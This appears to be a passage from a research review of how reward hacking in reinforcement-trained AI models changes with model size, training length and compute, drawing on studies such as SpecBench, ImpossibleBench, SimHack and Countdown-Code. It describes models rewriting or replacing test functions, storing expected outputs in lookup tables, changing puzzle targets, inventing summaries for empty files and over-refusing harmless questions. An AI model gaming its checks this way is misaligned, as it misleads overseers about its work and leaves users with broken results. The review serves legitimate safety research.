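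| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Abrupt fall |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | Penalizes health costs too little | No fall |
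| Epidemic | Ignores political costs | Abrupt fall |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No fall |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No fall |
| Blood glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Gradual fall |

The clearest exploit appeared in a simulation of cars joining a motorway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

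Some made-up numbers show why this gives a higher reward. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone drives at 27 metres per second, the average speed is 27. If it stays on the ramp and the others keep driving at 30, the average is 28.5. The stopped car adds only one zero to the 20 speeds being averaged, even though it never reaches its destination. This is edge instantiation on a small scale, since the proxy leaves one car's journey time unconstrained and the best-scoring policy makes it extreme.

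Two of the other falls in true reward look less like tricks. In the epidemic simulator, the policy receives daily test results and can tighten, loosen or keep restrictions. Larger networks tightened them sooner, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also penalizes the political damage from restrictions imposed before the public sees much illness.

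In the glucose simulator, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's health risk. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks used so much extra insulin that their treatment still cost more overall. Whether a patient would prefer the larger network therefore depends on whether they care more about health or money. In both simulators, the larger network was better at what the proxy rewarded. The reward was still flawed because the designers had left out a cost, and the harm came from that cost.

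In Riverraid, by contrast, both the proxy reward and the normal game score rose with network size. The player flies a plane along a river and normally scores by shooting enemies, but the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better, shot less and survived much longer, and they earned points for passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned a high proxy reward for doing nothing, but this didn't lead to a general decline in game score with size.

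Pan and colleagues also varied three other resources. In Riverraid, training for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Larger networks did not lower the true reward with either Riverraid proxy. Finer control of the cars' acceleration, and more testing for infections, lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. These two results are weak evidence that training optimized harder, since a stronger optimizer should also have raised the proxy reward.

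The abrupt falls make this kind of exploit hard to predict from smaller networks. Comparing the flawed reward with the true one beforehand wouldn't have helped much either, because the two were positively correlated in most cases, including several where the true reward later fell. Pan and colleagues tried to flag bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted smaller policy, but each detector they tabulated did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

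These results support the first view, but it's unclear how far they apply to current models. The networks were tiny (the trusted policy for the motorway had one hidden layer of four units) and learned only from the flawed reward. A small network that merges as intended may not have learned to do anything else. A pretrained language model, by contrast, can often do the intended task before reinforcement learning starts.

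### Larger vision models that refuse too much

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports that larger models hacked their rewards less. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters. Given an image and a question, they had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A much larger model from the same family judged the outputs, counting needless refusals, stock phrases and answers that ignored the question as hacks.

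The outcome-only reward scored just the decision to answer or refuse. The answer-aware reward gave this decision less weight and added credit for words shared with a reference answer. Quality change in the table is the average change in a model's score from before to after reinforcement learning, with scores ranging from 0 to 10.

| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Quality change, answer-aware |
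|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | +0.21 |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | +0.48 |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | +0.01 |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | +0.22 |

With 320 test questions, differences of two or three points mean little, but the fall from 25.5% to 11.9% is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. However, training with the outcome-only reward lowered average quality at every model size, by 0.98 points at 2B and 0.64 at 32B. For the 32B model, 54.9% of answers were worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

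The point values of the outcome-only reward suggest why the hacking rate fell while quality still suffered. Refusing a risky question earns 3 points and answering it costs 3. Answering a harmless question earns 1.5 and refusing it costs 1.5. If a model thinks a question is risky with probability $p$, refusing earns an expected

$$3p - 1.5(1-p)$$

and answering earns the negative of that, so refusing pays whenever $p$ is above one third. About 36% of the training questions were risky. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would therefore do best by refusing everything, for an average of about 0.12 points. A model that always decided correctly would average about 2.04. So refusing everything is what a weak model falls back on, and a more capable model earns more by giving it up.

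The outcome-only reward has another flaw, which remains even when the model is more capable. The reward doesn't measure the content of an answer and deducts 0.01 points per word, so a short, empty answer to a harmless question scores higher than a full one. This may be why quality fell even in the 32B model.

In one test, the study removed the advantage of honest work by making the exploit score higher than any other output, and larger size no longer reliably protected against hacking. The reward was 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and minus 1 point for most other outputs. Among models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the effect of size depended on the algorithm used to turn rewards into updates. As size increased, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% under DAPO, but stayed at 67–68% under RLOO and between 48% and 53% under GRPO. Under RLOO, the share of harmless questions that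 the model handled worse than before training rose with size, from 79.5% to 86.1%.

The hacking rates also include hacks the model would have produced without training, and larger models may have started out with fewer. The study partly addresses this by looking only at outputs that earned more proxy reward than the starting model's output for the same question. Under both rewards, hacks were more common among these outputs than among all outputs, at both 2B and 32B. So training reinforced hacks at both ends of the size range, but the comparison doesn't show whether it did so more or less strongly in the larger model.

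### False credit from a weak grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, as the weak grader for medical answers. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the grader were rejected by all three reference-panel models. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for each of the 7B, 14B and 32B policies.

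The share of new credits that are false can rise without any increase in false credit. Suppose the grader newly credits 100 criteria early in training, 39 of them falsely. If the policy later improves more slowly, the grader might give only 21 genuine new credits and 39 false ones again, which would raise the share to 65%. For the 7B policy, though, an outside test confirmed that something had gone wrong. Its score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations graded on physician-written criteria, peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

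The panel gave the larger policies better marks, but it used the same list of criteria as the weak grader, and that list was itself a flawed reward. About 90% of the list's weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to things an answer should avoid or get right.

The effect was large when the researchers trained the 7B policy with a much better grader. Three judge models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without the criteria. The panel's higher scores for the larger policies may therefore overstate how good their answers were.

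The choice of grader mattered much more than the size of the policy. With the better grader, the share of new credits that the panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and didn't rise during training. The third view would predict this.

### Programs that pass only the visible tests

*SpecBench* gives coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see and run tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests that combine them. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The benchmark defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones.

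The gap was smaller for more capable agents and larger for longer tasks. At the 90th percentile, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

One agent exploited the visible tests when asked to write a C compiler. It first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it stored the expected outputs for the visible tests in a 2,900-line lookup table. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever program did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

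Such deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't recognize columns from a joined table. A programmer who wasn't trying to game the tests could easily make the same mistake.

A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 built under constant human supervision also had a 14.5-point gap, although nobody had optimized it against *SpecBench*'s tests. Most of the hidden tests it failed contained invalid programs, which it accepted instead of rejecting. *SpecBench* treats this as reward hacking too, since the test suite used to develop the compiler contained no invalid programs. But one could equally call it ordinary incomplete testing.

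A further experiment, which added tests of combined features to the visible set, helps separate lack of ability from lack of incentive. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could apparently do the work once the visible tests required it. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, which suggests that the work was too hard for the agent.

Giving agents more search didn't close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. This is clearer in an earlier study by the same team, included in the appendix. Agents had up to 100 steps to speed up 43 small GPU programs, and the researchers checked whether each faster program also sped up a full training workload. The share of tasks with a speed-up in isolation exceeded the share with a speed-up in the full workload by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

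In this line of work, more capable models had smaller gaps, while more optimization by the same models tended to widen them. Larger models and longer searches usually come together, so a study that varies both at once could find either trend.

### Failed work and failed cheating

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) distinguishes exploits from ordinary mistakes by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A program that follows the instructions fails these tests, so any program that passes must have violated the instructions.

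By this measure, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of tasks in one set based on real software repositories. However, newer and more capable Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions also mattered: on one set of short coding problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. How a developer trains and instructs a model can evidently affect how much it cheats more than its general capability does.

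*SpecBench* and *ImpossibleBench* have opposite biases. Suppose that a weak and a strong model both pass all the visible tests in *SpecBench*, but on 5% of tasks each does so with a lookup table that fails every hidden test. On the other tasks, the weak model's programs fail 40% of the hidden tests and the strong model's fail 15%. The average gap between visible and hidden pass rates is then 43 points for the weak model and about 19 for the strong one, even though they exploit the tests equally often.

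On impossible tasks, by contrast, a failed attempt to cheat looks the same as not cheating. If the weak model tries to cheat on 30% of tasks and succeeds half the time, its cheating rate is 15%. If the strong model tries on 20% and succeeds nine times out of ten, its rate is 18%, which is higher although it tries less often. The two benchmarks can therefore show opposite trends even if each model's inclination to cheat is the same on both.

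In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tried to reduce the effect of skill by including exploits that require little skill. In one of their eight settings, a model has to summarize several articles, but one of the files is empty. The model has information that the grading script checks only whether every answer exists and has the right format, so it can get full marks by inventing a summary for the empty file. Even in this setting, some models that hadn't yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning struggled to get far enough to cheat.

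They also compared four models with their own earlier versions from before that training. The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. Both models in each pair share the same starting network, so size can't explain the rise, although some of it may reflect greater skill. The increase was much larger in coding settings, which resemble some of the tasks the models had trained on.

### What the conflicting results have in common

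In the coding benchmarks, the agent sees the flawed test suite but isn't trained on it. The results therefore depend on habits from earlier training, which differed between developers. They don't show what would happen if the same developer trained a small and a large model on the same flawed tests. Pan and colleagues did train models on flawed rewards, as did the studies of image and medical questions, but their results still conflict.

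Whether honest work can earn as much as the exploit may explain more.

| Experiment | Trained on the flawed reward | Can honest work score as well as the exploit? | Effect of greater size or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | Yes | No | Exploit appears |
| Riverraid without shooting | Yes | Good flying raises both rewards | Both rewards rise |
| Image questions, answer-aware reward | Yes | Mostly | Less hacking |
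| Image questions, one rewarded sentence | Yes | No | Depends on the algorithm |
| Medical answers, weak grader | Yes | No, false credit adds to real credit | Similar growth in false credit |
| Long programs | No | Yes, if the agent can write them | Smaller gap |
| Impossible coding tasks | No | No | Usually more cheating |

Greater capability reduced exploitation most clearly where honest work was rewarded and weaker models couldn't yet do it well. It reduced exploitation less, or increased it, where the exploit earned more reward than any honest work. This fits the earlier point that scale matters mainly when the extreme policy earns more reward. The pattern comes from comparing very different experiments after the fact, so it needs a direct test.

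If the pattern is right, stronger models will look better on most tasks that developers know how to check, because those tasks have solutions that pass. On tasks beyond the model's ability, such as the C compiler, an honest attempt fails and scores lower than an exploit that gets nearly full marks.

### A comparison that would isolate size

The medical experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of model size, since its three policies came from one model family and shared the same prompts, grader and training settings. However, it had no known exploit that researchers could count directly before and after training.

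A better experiment would train at least four sizes of one pretrained model on coding tasks with a planted loophole, such as an editable file of expected answers, that even the smallest model should be able to use. The environment would log every attempt to use the loophole, so that wrong programs aren't counted as exploits and failed attempts to cheat aren't counted as honest. Researchers could sample the models before training to choose one group of tasks that every size sometimes solves honestly and another that none does. They would also test two rewards, one that scores the exploit the same as a correct program and one that scores it higher.

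Comparing final exploit rates would be misleading if larger models exploited the reward more often to begin with. A fairer measure is how much training multiplies the ratio of exploits to failed attempts. Suppose training takes a small model from one exploit per 10,000 failures to one per 100, and a large model from one per 1,000 to one per 10. The large model ends up with ten times as many exploits per failure, but training multiplied the ratio by 100 in both models.

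With a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy predicts the same multiplication at every model size, as long as the rewards and the penalty are the same and the runs get close to the optimum. If larger models showed a larger multiplication after moving equally far in KL, training would be exploiting the reward harder in them, as the first view claims. If the multiplication stayed constant, any remaining difference in exploit rates would come from what the models could already do before training and how often they solved the tasks honestly.

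## Whether longer reinforcement learning brings more reward hacking

Whether a run looks successful can depend on when it stops. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, the share of programs that worked peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the flawed tests climbed to 86%. Other runs have trained for hundreds of steps with a loophole available and not collapsed this way. The difference depends on how an exploit goes from a rare accident to the policy's usual behaviour.

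### How a rare exploit takes over

An exploit spreads only if it turns up in a rollout and scores better than other attempts at the same problem. The update then makes the exploit more likely in later rollouts, so training reinforces it more often.

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, an algorithm that computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 passes the tests with an exploit and the other 15 fail. The exploit's advantage is about 3.9, and each failure's is about −0.26. If seven of those 15 pass without an exploit instead, all eight passing rollouts, including the exploit, have an advantage of 1.

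A simple model of the takeover assumes that every step adds a constant 0.05 to the exploit's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of rollouts that use it. This multiplies the odds by about 1.05 per step. The exploit reaches half of all rollouts when its log-odds reach zero, so from a starting share $p_0$ it needs

$$t_{50} = \frac{1}{0.05} \ln \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

steps. That comes to about 184 steps from 1 in 10,000 and about 92 from 1 in 100, so making an exploit a hundred times rarer only doubles the wait.

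Growth of this kind looks sudden. An exploit that starts in 1 in 10,000 rollouts reaches 1% of them at step 92, 9% at step 138, 50% at step 184 and 91% at step 230. If this model were right, almost any exploit would spread to most rollouts in a long enough run, and developers could prevent that only by stopping the run in time.

### Rare exploits grow more slowly

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by Prime Intellect, a company that sells AI training infrastructure, allows a rough test of constant growth. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned reward for using a particular word that was not in the prompt. Each run rewarded a different word, and some words were much rarer than others in the model's stories before training.

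Constant growth turns out to be too fast for the rare words. One reason is that groups in which no story contains the word teach the model nothing about it. In expectation, the push on the word's log-odds is proportional to $p(1-p)$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is itself proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so growth per step is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

At a share of 1%, an exploit therefore grows about a fifth as fast as it does at 50%. Solving for the time to reach half gives a wait proportional to

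$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}} - \sqrt{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}$$

The table compares both models with the results, after setting each to match the most common of the five words.

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to half, observed | Constant growth | Slower growth when rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 |
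| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 63 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | just over 100 | 29 | 87 |

The run for "Tuesday" ended at step 100, when the word appeared in 47.7% of stories. Neither model fits every row, but only the second comes close to the result for the rarest word. The three lowest shares are imprecise because they correspond to one, two and three appearances in 640 samples.

Rarity therefore seems to give more protection than it would under constant growth. Under the second model, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs about ten times as long to take over as one that starts at 1 in 100. Very rare exploits take over even more slowly than this model predicts, because most groups of rollouts contain no example of them. But Prime Intellect found no starting share low enough to stop the takeover, and even "Tuesday", which has nothing to do with forests, appeared in close to half of the stories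 after 100 steps.

### Honest work competes with the exploit

A short run can be enough to increase reward hacking if the exploit is already common. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, models that had learned some hacks from fine-tuning went through 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 responses in each. The share of answers that the tests accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

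Correct answers became less common, which is surprising because the tests accepted them too. The number of accepted hacks per correct answer rose from about 1.3 before training to about 44 after it. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty predicts that this ratio stays constant when both earn the same reward, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

Real networks don't treat outputs separately. Training probably reinforces general ways of working, so each failed attempt at an honest solution makes the model less likely to try honestly again. An exploit that nearly always passes has few such failures. If so, whether training favors the exploit depends on how much more often it passes than honest attempts do, not on whether a correct answer and a hack score the same.

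The constant-growth model can include this by multiplying the 0.05 per step by the share of honest attempts that fail, assuming the exploit always passes.

| Honest attempts that pass | Steps from 1 in 10,000 to half | Steps from 1 in 100 to half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 184 | 92 |
| 1 in 2 | 368 | 184 |
| 9 in 10 | 1,842 | 919 |

If the policy also gets better at honest work during the run, the exploit's growth slows further and may stop before it becomes dominant. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the same run length can be safe on one set of tasks and not on another.

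Wu and Tang found direct evidence of this competition in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026). They trained a 4B and a 3B model on medium and hard programming problems and let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests. In the first ten steps or so, the models rewrote it in many rollouts, but they filled it with new tests that their own programs couldn't pass. They then went back to trying to solve the problems honestly. From about step 25, they rewrote the function again, replacing the tests with print statements that couldn't fail, and hacking became dominant. All five runs of each model followed this pattern.

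Easier problems prevented the second wave of hacking in the 4B model but not in the 3B model, which solved fewer of them. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner hacking took over, so the reward from correct rollouts had been delaying it.

This early dip also makes forecasting harder. Anyone who looked at step 20 would have seen hacking declining and might have concluded that training was removing it.

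### Some exploits need time to develop

Constant growth also assumes that the exploit exists from the start, but a model can learn the skills it needs for the exploit during a long run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* tracked three abilities as its model trained. The model could judge whether its own programs were correct by about step 27, recognize what the tests would accept by about step 47, and reason about how to exploit them by about step 103. Hacking became frequent about 60 steps later.

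The model also became more likely to acknowledge that its hacked programs were wrong. It did so in 11% of cases at step 40, when it usually described them as correct solutions, and in 74% by step 200. A policy may therefore find an exploit by chance and only later use it knowingly, which fits Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever happened to earn it.

Flaws in the same kind of reward can also take different amounts of time to surface. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied six shortcuts for getting high scores from a grader that uses a list of criteria. Shortcuts in tone and word choice tended to appear early, while self-praise emerged later. A short training run could therefore reveal the early shortcuts but miss self-praise.

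### SimHack's 325 runs

*SimHack* provides the largest set of evidence. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, using 16 to 64 rollouts per problem. For each run, they recorded the hacking onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

In 305 of the 325 runs, the prompt mentioned a function called `run_tests()` without showing it, so the model could write its own version and pass that instead. In the other 20, the model saw a few example tests and could write their answers into its program. One program meant to count the ways to colour a grid returned fixed numbers for three grids and zero for all others.

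In the first environment, the team counted a rollout as a hack if it replaced the tests with weaker ones, even if the program also solved the problem. The onset of hacking there is therefore the point when tampering with the tests became normal, which may be earlier than when the model stopped writing real solutions.

**Starting rate.** Some policies that hacked more before training took longer to reach onset than policies that hacked less. This would contradict both growth models above if all else were equal, but the training set-ups also differed, and the policies may have differed in how often they solved problems honestly.

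Reward hacking began after fewer training steps when there were more rollouts per problem, but going from 16 to 64 rollouts per problem also quadruples the rollouts in each step. If hacking then began in half as many steps, the policy would still have produced twice as many rollouts before it began. The finding therefore doesn't show that larger groups cause more hacking for the same compute.

The usual learning rate was $7 \times 10^{-5}$. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the 4B runs apparently all ended before the onset of reward hacking. The team counts such runs as if onset came at the final step, which would explain why every prediction for this set-up had zero error. With a lower learning rate, the same number of steps applies less optimization pressure, so comparing runs by steps alone can mislead.

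**Order of problems.** Training on easy problems first led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct programs remain to compete with any exploit the policy has found.

To look for better orders, the team built a simulator that tracks how likely a policy is to solve, hack or fail each problem. Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in a behaviour's log-odds since training began. In simplified form, each step gives

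$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1 + \eta_t A_t)\,\Delta_t + \eta_t b_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. The term $b_t$ adds a direct push and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the change so far. If $A_t$ is zero and $\eta_t b_t$ is always 0.05, this is the constant-growth model. In the simulator, both terms depend on which behaviours the latest rollouts contained, and a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others.

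This spread between problems may explain why stored answers came to dominate in the runs with visible examples, even though programs that passed only the examples were more often ordinary wrong answers. Storing answers works on any problem with visible examples, while a particular wrong algorithm that happens to pass on one problem rarely helps on others.

The team tried out many problem orders in the simulator, picked four promising ones, and used them in real training. Hacking began after 96.6% more steps on average than with four standard orders, and the share of correct, untampered programs before then was slightly higher. All eight orders used the same problems and the same flawed reward, so a run's length doesn't determine its hacking rate even when the loophole stays open.

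### What SimHack suggests about model size

Deng and colleagues study two model sizes but don't report how many steps earlier or later onset came in the larger one. Their predictions give indirect evidence. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model, gave it the 4B model's behaviour before training, and used it to predict onset in the larger model under eight set-ups. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average.

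By comparison, when ten real runs with identical settings were split into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average. Onset varies a lot by chance alone, so a single pair of runs is very weak evidence about the effect of length or size.

The simulator was fitted only to the smaller model, so it should have predicted onset too late for the larger one if the hack shifted the larger model's behaviour much more strongly. Its accuracy suggests that the two models respond to rewards in similar ways and that much of the difference comes from how they behave before training. This fits the view that training does not optimize larger models harder. But two sizes from one family are limited evidence, and a simulator can be roughly accurate even if its assumptions are wrong.

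In another experiment, which rewarded the word "silver" in short texts, Prime Intellect compared a 1B model with a 3B model. Without extra instructions, hacking began to rise sharply at step 64 in the 1B model and at step 66 in the 3B model. If runs vary as much here as in *SimHack*, that gap is too small to show a difference between the models.

### Hacks inherited from fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fine-tuning can determine whether a long reinforcement learning run ends in reward hacking.

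The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model edits two files, one with the puzzle and its answer and one with the test. One model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It failed, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175, and changed the target to 175. Other models rewrote the test so that it always passed.

With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack, and the others got better at the puzzles. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 190 (1.2%) were hacks that had gone undetected because they passed the test. After that, most of the larger models began exploiting the test within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up hacking 96% of puzzles. When the team removed the hacks from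 the fine-tuning data, the same model's hacking rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of puzzles.

Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack, even with the contaminated data. Smaller models were generally more resistant to hacking, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the team updated all the weights in the 3B and 4B models and only small added adapters in the 7B and 8B models.

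A further experiment on three small models is more informative about run length. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned each model on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. For one model, the share of hacks affected only how soon hacking rose, and all three runs reached a rate of about 80%, as the growth models predict. But the other two models levelled off at lower rates when only 5% of the solutions were hacks. One reached 19%, compared with 45% to 52% when the share was higher. More training steps would probably have done little to close that gap.

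The cheating also carried over to new tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating before any of this training, and 41% were after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The model wrote expected answers into its programs, whereas on the puzzles it had learned to change the test. A language model judged which solutions were cheating, and its judgments agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

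The rise from 4% to 41% covers both stages of training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B gives a cleaner comparison because its rate was still 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning. Testing that model only after fine-tuning would have missed the tendency that reinforcement learning brought out.

### Longer runs without more hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended runs of Qwen3-4B on relatively easy coding problems from 400 to 800 steps. They found no statistically significant difference in hacking or in honest performance, and each run ended close to where it had been at step 400. The extra steps should have had a large effect if rare exploits always kept growing. If an exploit's log-odds rose by 0.05 per step, 400 more steps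 would multiply its odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

Doubling the length of the runs didn't produce the hacking that was missing at step 400, so either the exploit had stopped gaining probability or the policy no longer produced it. Competition from honest solutions could explain this, because the model could solve about half of these problems before training. The team didn't extend its runs on harder problems, where more steps would be most likely to matter. This result is also weak evidence about runs ten or a hundred times longer.

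*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit EleutherAI, is a less expected negative result because the researchers were trying to produce hacking. They built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit and put hints about the exploit in each one. They then trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the mix of exploits, the settings and the number of attempts. Hacking developed "very slowly, if at all" unless they told the models to look for it.

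In an example run, the gap between the reward from the flawed checker and the reward from a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. The gap also overstates the amount of hacking, because many of the programs that contributed to it were honest attempts with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

A lack of skill doesn't fully explain this. EleutherAI fine-tuned two other models, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, on half of the exploit types. When told to look for hacks, both found about 35% of the exploits they hadn't seen before. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen could evidently find exploits but rarely did so unless told to look. Yet Qwen models hacked readily in *SimHack*. The difference may be that replacing a test function carries over easily from one problem to the next, whereas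 26 different exploits each have to be discovered separately.

In a later experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, and the model's hacking rate on new kinds of exploit rose from about 3 in 10,000 attempts to 61%. Early in training, the reasoning before most successful hacks didn't mention exploiting anything, but later it usually did. Because this was supervised training, it doesn't show how fast reinforcement learning would produce the same rise. But it suggests that the earliest hacks in a run may be accidents, which monitors looking for suspicious reasoning would tend to miss.

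"Slowly" also means that a longer run might still produce more reward hacking. EleutherAI could only study runs within its compute budget, so its result can't distinguish an exploit that has stalled from one that needs ten times as many steps.

### When more steps lead to more hacking

Training length matters most when the policy can find an exploit but doesn't yet use it often. Such a policy can look safe in a short run and hack most of the time in a longer one. If the exploit never turns up and the policy isn't developing the skills for it, more training won't reinforce it. If the exploit already makes up a large share of rollouts, as in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 20 rounds can be enough to reinforce it.

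The intended task also has to remain hard enough that the exploit brings more reward than honest work. The easy coding problems and *SimHack*'s orderings both suggest that honest success can limit hacking, and *From Rebound to Remedy* shows that hacking starts sooner when honest success counts for less. But solving the task only protects against hacking if the exploit adds nothing to the score. In Prime Intellect's experiments with "silver", the model could follow all the instructions and still gain reward by adding the word. Hacking took over after 47 to 51 steps when the writing task was trivially easy, 58 to 77 when the model could still improve at it, and 38 when it was practically impossible.

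Finally, the reward has to stay flawed long enough for hacking to spread. Lu and colleagues held hacking below 1% even when their repairs took effect 50 steps late, because the exploits were still rare. In the constant-growth model with 256 rollouts per step, an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 rollouts appears about 50 times in the 23,600 rollouts before it reaches 1%. A monitor that reads every rollout has a reasonable chance of catching it then, which would give developers about 92 more steps before it reached half of rollouts. Developers who spot-checked 1% of rollouts would probably see at most one or two examples before the exploit reached 1%.

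Longer training therefore strengthens optimization toward an exploit when all three conditions hold, which supports the view that compute makes training optimize harder. But the same number of steps has produced almost complete hacking in some experiments and almost none in others, so run length alone is a poor predictor. Most of these runs lasted only a few hundred steps on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Frontier runs last longer and cover far more environments, which gives a policy more chances to encounter an unrepaired loophole on a task it can't yet do.

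## How far more reinforcement learning compute can move a model

Developers have increased reinforcement learning compute very quickly. Khatri and colleagues note that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, its previous reasoning model, and that xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Optimization strength is growing in the sense of reach if the extra compute lets a model do things that its starting version would practically never do. If the compute mostly makes the model more reliable at things it could already do, optimization strength is growing less than the increase in compute suggests. Greater reliability can still be harmful, because it can make a rare exploit common.

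### Ord's estimate

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Inference compute is the compute a model uses to answer a question. In reasoning models, much of it goes into the chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering.

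His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. When compute grew about 100-fold, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from roughly 20% to 80% if the compute was used for inference, but only from about 33% to 66% if it was used for reinforcement learning. A later OpenAI chart of the training of both o1 and o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

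Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 points for inference and about 16 for reinforcement learning. Because the gain from reinforcement learning is about half as large, it needs about twice as many tenfold increases to match inference. Matching $x$ times more inference compute therefore takes about $x^2$ times more reinforcement learning compute, so ten times more reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times more inference. Ord finds that ratio between o1 and o3, since o3 needed about a third as many tokens (word fragments) for the same score. He also finds it between o3 and GPT-5, but that comparison supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, which he assumes.

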